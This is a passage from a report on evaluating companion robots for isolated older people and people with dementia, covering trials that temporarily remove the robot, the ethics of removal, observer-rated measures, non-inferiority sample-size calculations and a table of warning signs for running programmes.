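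Some studies find that the benefits last. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* pooled 20 randomised trials and found an effect of 0.29 standard deviations from robot care and 0.28 for its maintenance. In Osaka, one woman said that RoBoHoN had made her more open with other people and that this had lasted. Another still opened her curtains and got up on time. But a few people can be severely distressed even when the average effect is positive.

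Robot researchers could copy the design of Zhao and colleagues' chatbot trial. One group gave up AI for two weeks, and the comparison group gave it up for one day so that its members would also experience stopping and be less likely to drop out. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Two weeks after the longer break ended, the group that took it was still less lonely than the comparison group by 0.16 standard deviations, or between one and two points on a UCLA loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10.

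The result may not apply to isolated older people. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead of AI, which a person with nobody to ask cannot do. All participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

Two weeks may also be too short for a companion robot. Nine of the 13 people in Osaka said they had adjusted within a week, but three took a month or longer, and one of those three was still lonely after two months. An eight-week period, as in Hong Kong, would show whether early distress fades.

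Researchers should ask people what they miss when a robot is taken away. In *Living with a robot at home*, Hung, Case and colleagues (2026) studied a robot in Canadian care homes that carried video calls from relatives. After it was gone, one resident said, "I have a friend and he left. I liked seeing people through him." She had lost a way of seeing people, which a tablet might have restored. Another resident was not worried, because he had a phone by his bed.

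### Whether it is right to take a robot away

A planned removal, meant to test whether losing the robot hurts someone, may itself hurt them. The best argument for it is that many users will lose the robot anyway, because robots break, loans end and companies close. It is better to learn how someone copes during a temporary removal with a set end date, when staff are ready to help, than after a sudden failure.

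That argument depends on how the researchers carry out the break. They should explain it before the robot arrives, let the user choose the dates where possible, and return the robot early if she asks. If she relies on the robot to call for help, she needs an alarm button during the break. The *e-VITA study protocol*, for a virtual coach for older people in Europe and Japan, lists attachment and dependency as risks and has researchers keep in touch with users throughout.

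Excluding everyone who might be upset by a break from the robot would protect them but make the robot look safer than it is. A fairer solution is to let people refuse the break and to report how many did. A high refusal rate would be worth investigating, although wanting to keep a robot does not prove dependence.

Participants should also know what will happen to the device when the study ends. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (2024) describes a month-long smart speaker study in which older people could keep the device or receive its market price instead. This is kind and cheap to copy with a speaker, but with ElliQ someone would have to keep paying the $60 a month.

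Removal is hardest to justify for a person with dementia, who may forget that she agreed to it and know only that her companion is gone. The Osaka researchers suggest that some users at risk should keep the robot, or get it back if they still want it after a week. For people with advanced dementia, staff could learn a good deal by recording what they see during gaps in use that happen anyway, such as repairs and hospital stays.

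### People who cannot answer questionnaires

People with mild cognitive decline can still be asked how they feel. The Osaka participants, who averaged 24.9 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test, completed questionnaires and interviews. People with advanced dementia often can't do this, so someone else has to observe them.

That observer should not know who has had the robot. *Social robots in advanced dementia* compared PARO, a humanoid robot and a living dog, using raters who did not know which one each patient had received. The raters scored apathy, symptoms and quality of life. These scales describe a person's general condition and could miss distress that appears only when the robot is gone. Staff can separately record whether a resident searches for the robot, cries when they put it away, or leaves the lunch table early to get back to it. They can also count her visitors and the time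 she spends with other residents.

Signs of too little interest are just as important. In *Doll therapy in residential dementia care in China*, a trial protocol published in 2026, staff stop the session if a resident refuses the doll by pushing it away, repeatedly turning away or crying. The protocol also lists over-attachment as a possible harm. Robot programmes could adopt both measures almost unchanged.

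Khan and Blagrove suggest using wearable sensors to track heart rate and skin conductance, which change under stress. The wearer doesn't have to answer any questions, but a bath or an argument can also raise her heart rate. There is little evidence from studies with robots. An early PARO study found improved levels of stress hormones but had no comparison group. Moyle's trial had two comparison groups but did not take such measurements.

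### How many people a trial needs

To show that a robot does not displace human contact, a trial has to rule out a loss of contact large enough to matter. Its designers must choose the size of that loss, called the non-inferiority margin, in advance. The trial succeeds if the confidence interval for the difference in contacts excludes any loss that large or larger.

The number of people needed in each group is:

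n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the margin and σ is the standard deviation of the change in contacts. The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the robot safe to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of success if the robot has no effect on contact. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty that both groups add.

In the Tokyo data, Murayama and Takase's two groups have a combined standard deviation (σ) of about 15.9 contacts a month. With that σ, ruling out a loss of 4 contacts a month, or about one a week, requires about 246 people per group. Ruling out a loss of 7.4 a month, a fifth of the starting average, requires about 72 per group. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed.

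The Tokyo trial, whose interval reached down to −7.6, would have narrowly failed even a test with a margin of 7.4.

Real trials need more people than the formula gives. If a fifth of participants drop out over six months, the required 246 per group becomes about 308. If the robot actually reduces people's contacts by one a month, which the designers may consider harmless, the true effect is only 3 contacts from the margin, and the requirement rises from 246 to about 438 per group, before allowing for dropout. Better measurement reduces the number needed. If diaries lowered σ to 12, a trial with a margin of 4 would need only 141 people per group.

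A margin based on the average can also be too large for the most isolated people, since someone who has four contacts a month and loses four has none left. These people need a separate trial with a smaller margin. Their contact counts probably also vary less, which would help limit the sample size. If σ were 5, for example, the trial would need 98 people per group to exclude a loss of 2 contacts a month.

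A public programme could easily reach these numbers. New York planned to provide 834 robots, so it could have filled both groups of 308 by drawing lots to decide who received a robot first and who waited six months.

### Warning signs for a programme already running

A programme without a comparison group can still monitor individual users for signs of harm, but it must expect false alarms. Contacts in Tokyo varied so much that about 30% of people without a robot would have reported a drop of a fifth or more within four weeks, assuming the changes followed a normal curve. A trigger should therefore require a larger or longer change, and it should lead to a conversation before anyone restricts the robot.

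The triggers below are proposals unless the last column names a source. Even the sourced thresholds were set for other purposes or small groups, so a programme should adjust the triggers as it learns how often they correctly identify harmful over-engagement.

| Warning sign | Trigger | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less contact with people | A third below the level before the robot for two months, or the loss of any regular caller for someone with few | Ask what changed; help restore the contact; reduce the conversations the robot starts | Proposal |
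| Isolation | Lubben score drops below 12, or below 6 for family or friends | Offer a regular caller or visitor | Cut-offs from *Social isolation in the oldest-old*; use as a trigger is a proposal |
| Fewer outings | Half the usual number for a month, without illness or bad weather | Ask whether leaving the robot feels difficult; remove any pleas from its script | Proposal |
| Distress without the robot | Still wants it back more than a week after removal | Consider returning it; arrange human contact | Suggested in the Osaka study |
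| Refusal or distress in a person with dementia | Two sessions in a row | Clinician reviews the case; stop after three refusals in a row or if distress persists | *Doll therapy in residential dementia care in China*, for dolls |
| Less human care | Any cut in visits after delivery that the client did not request | Restore the visits unless the manager can show an unrelated reason | Proposal |
| Sudden silence | No use for two weeks | Phone or visit; record why the person stopped | Proposal |
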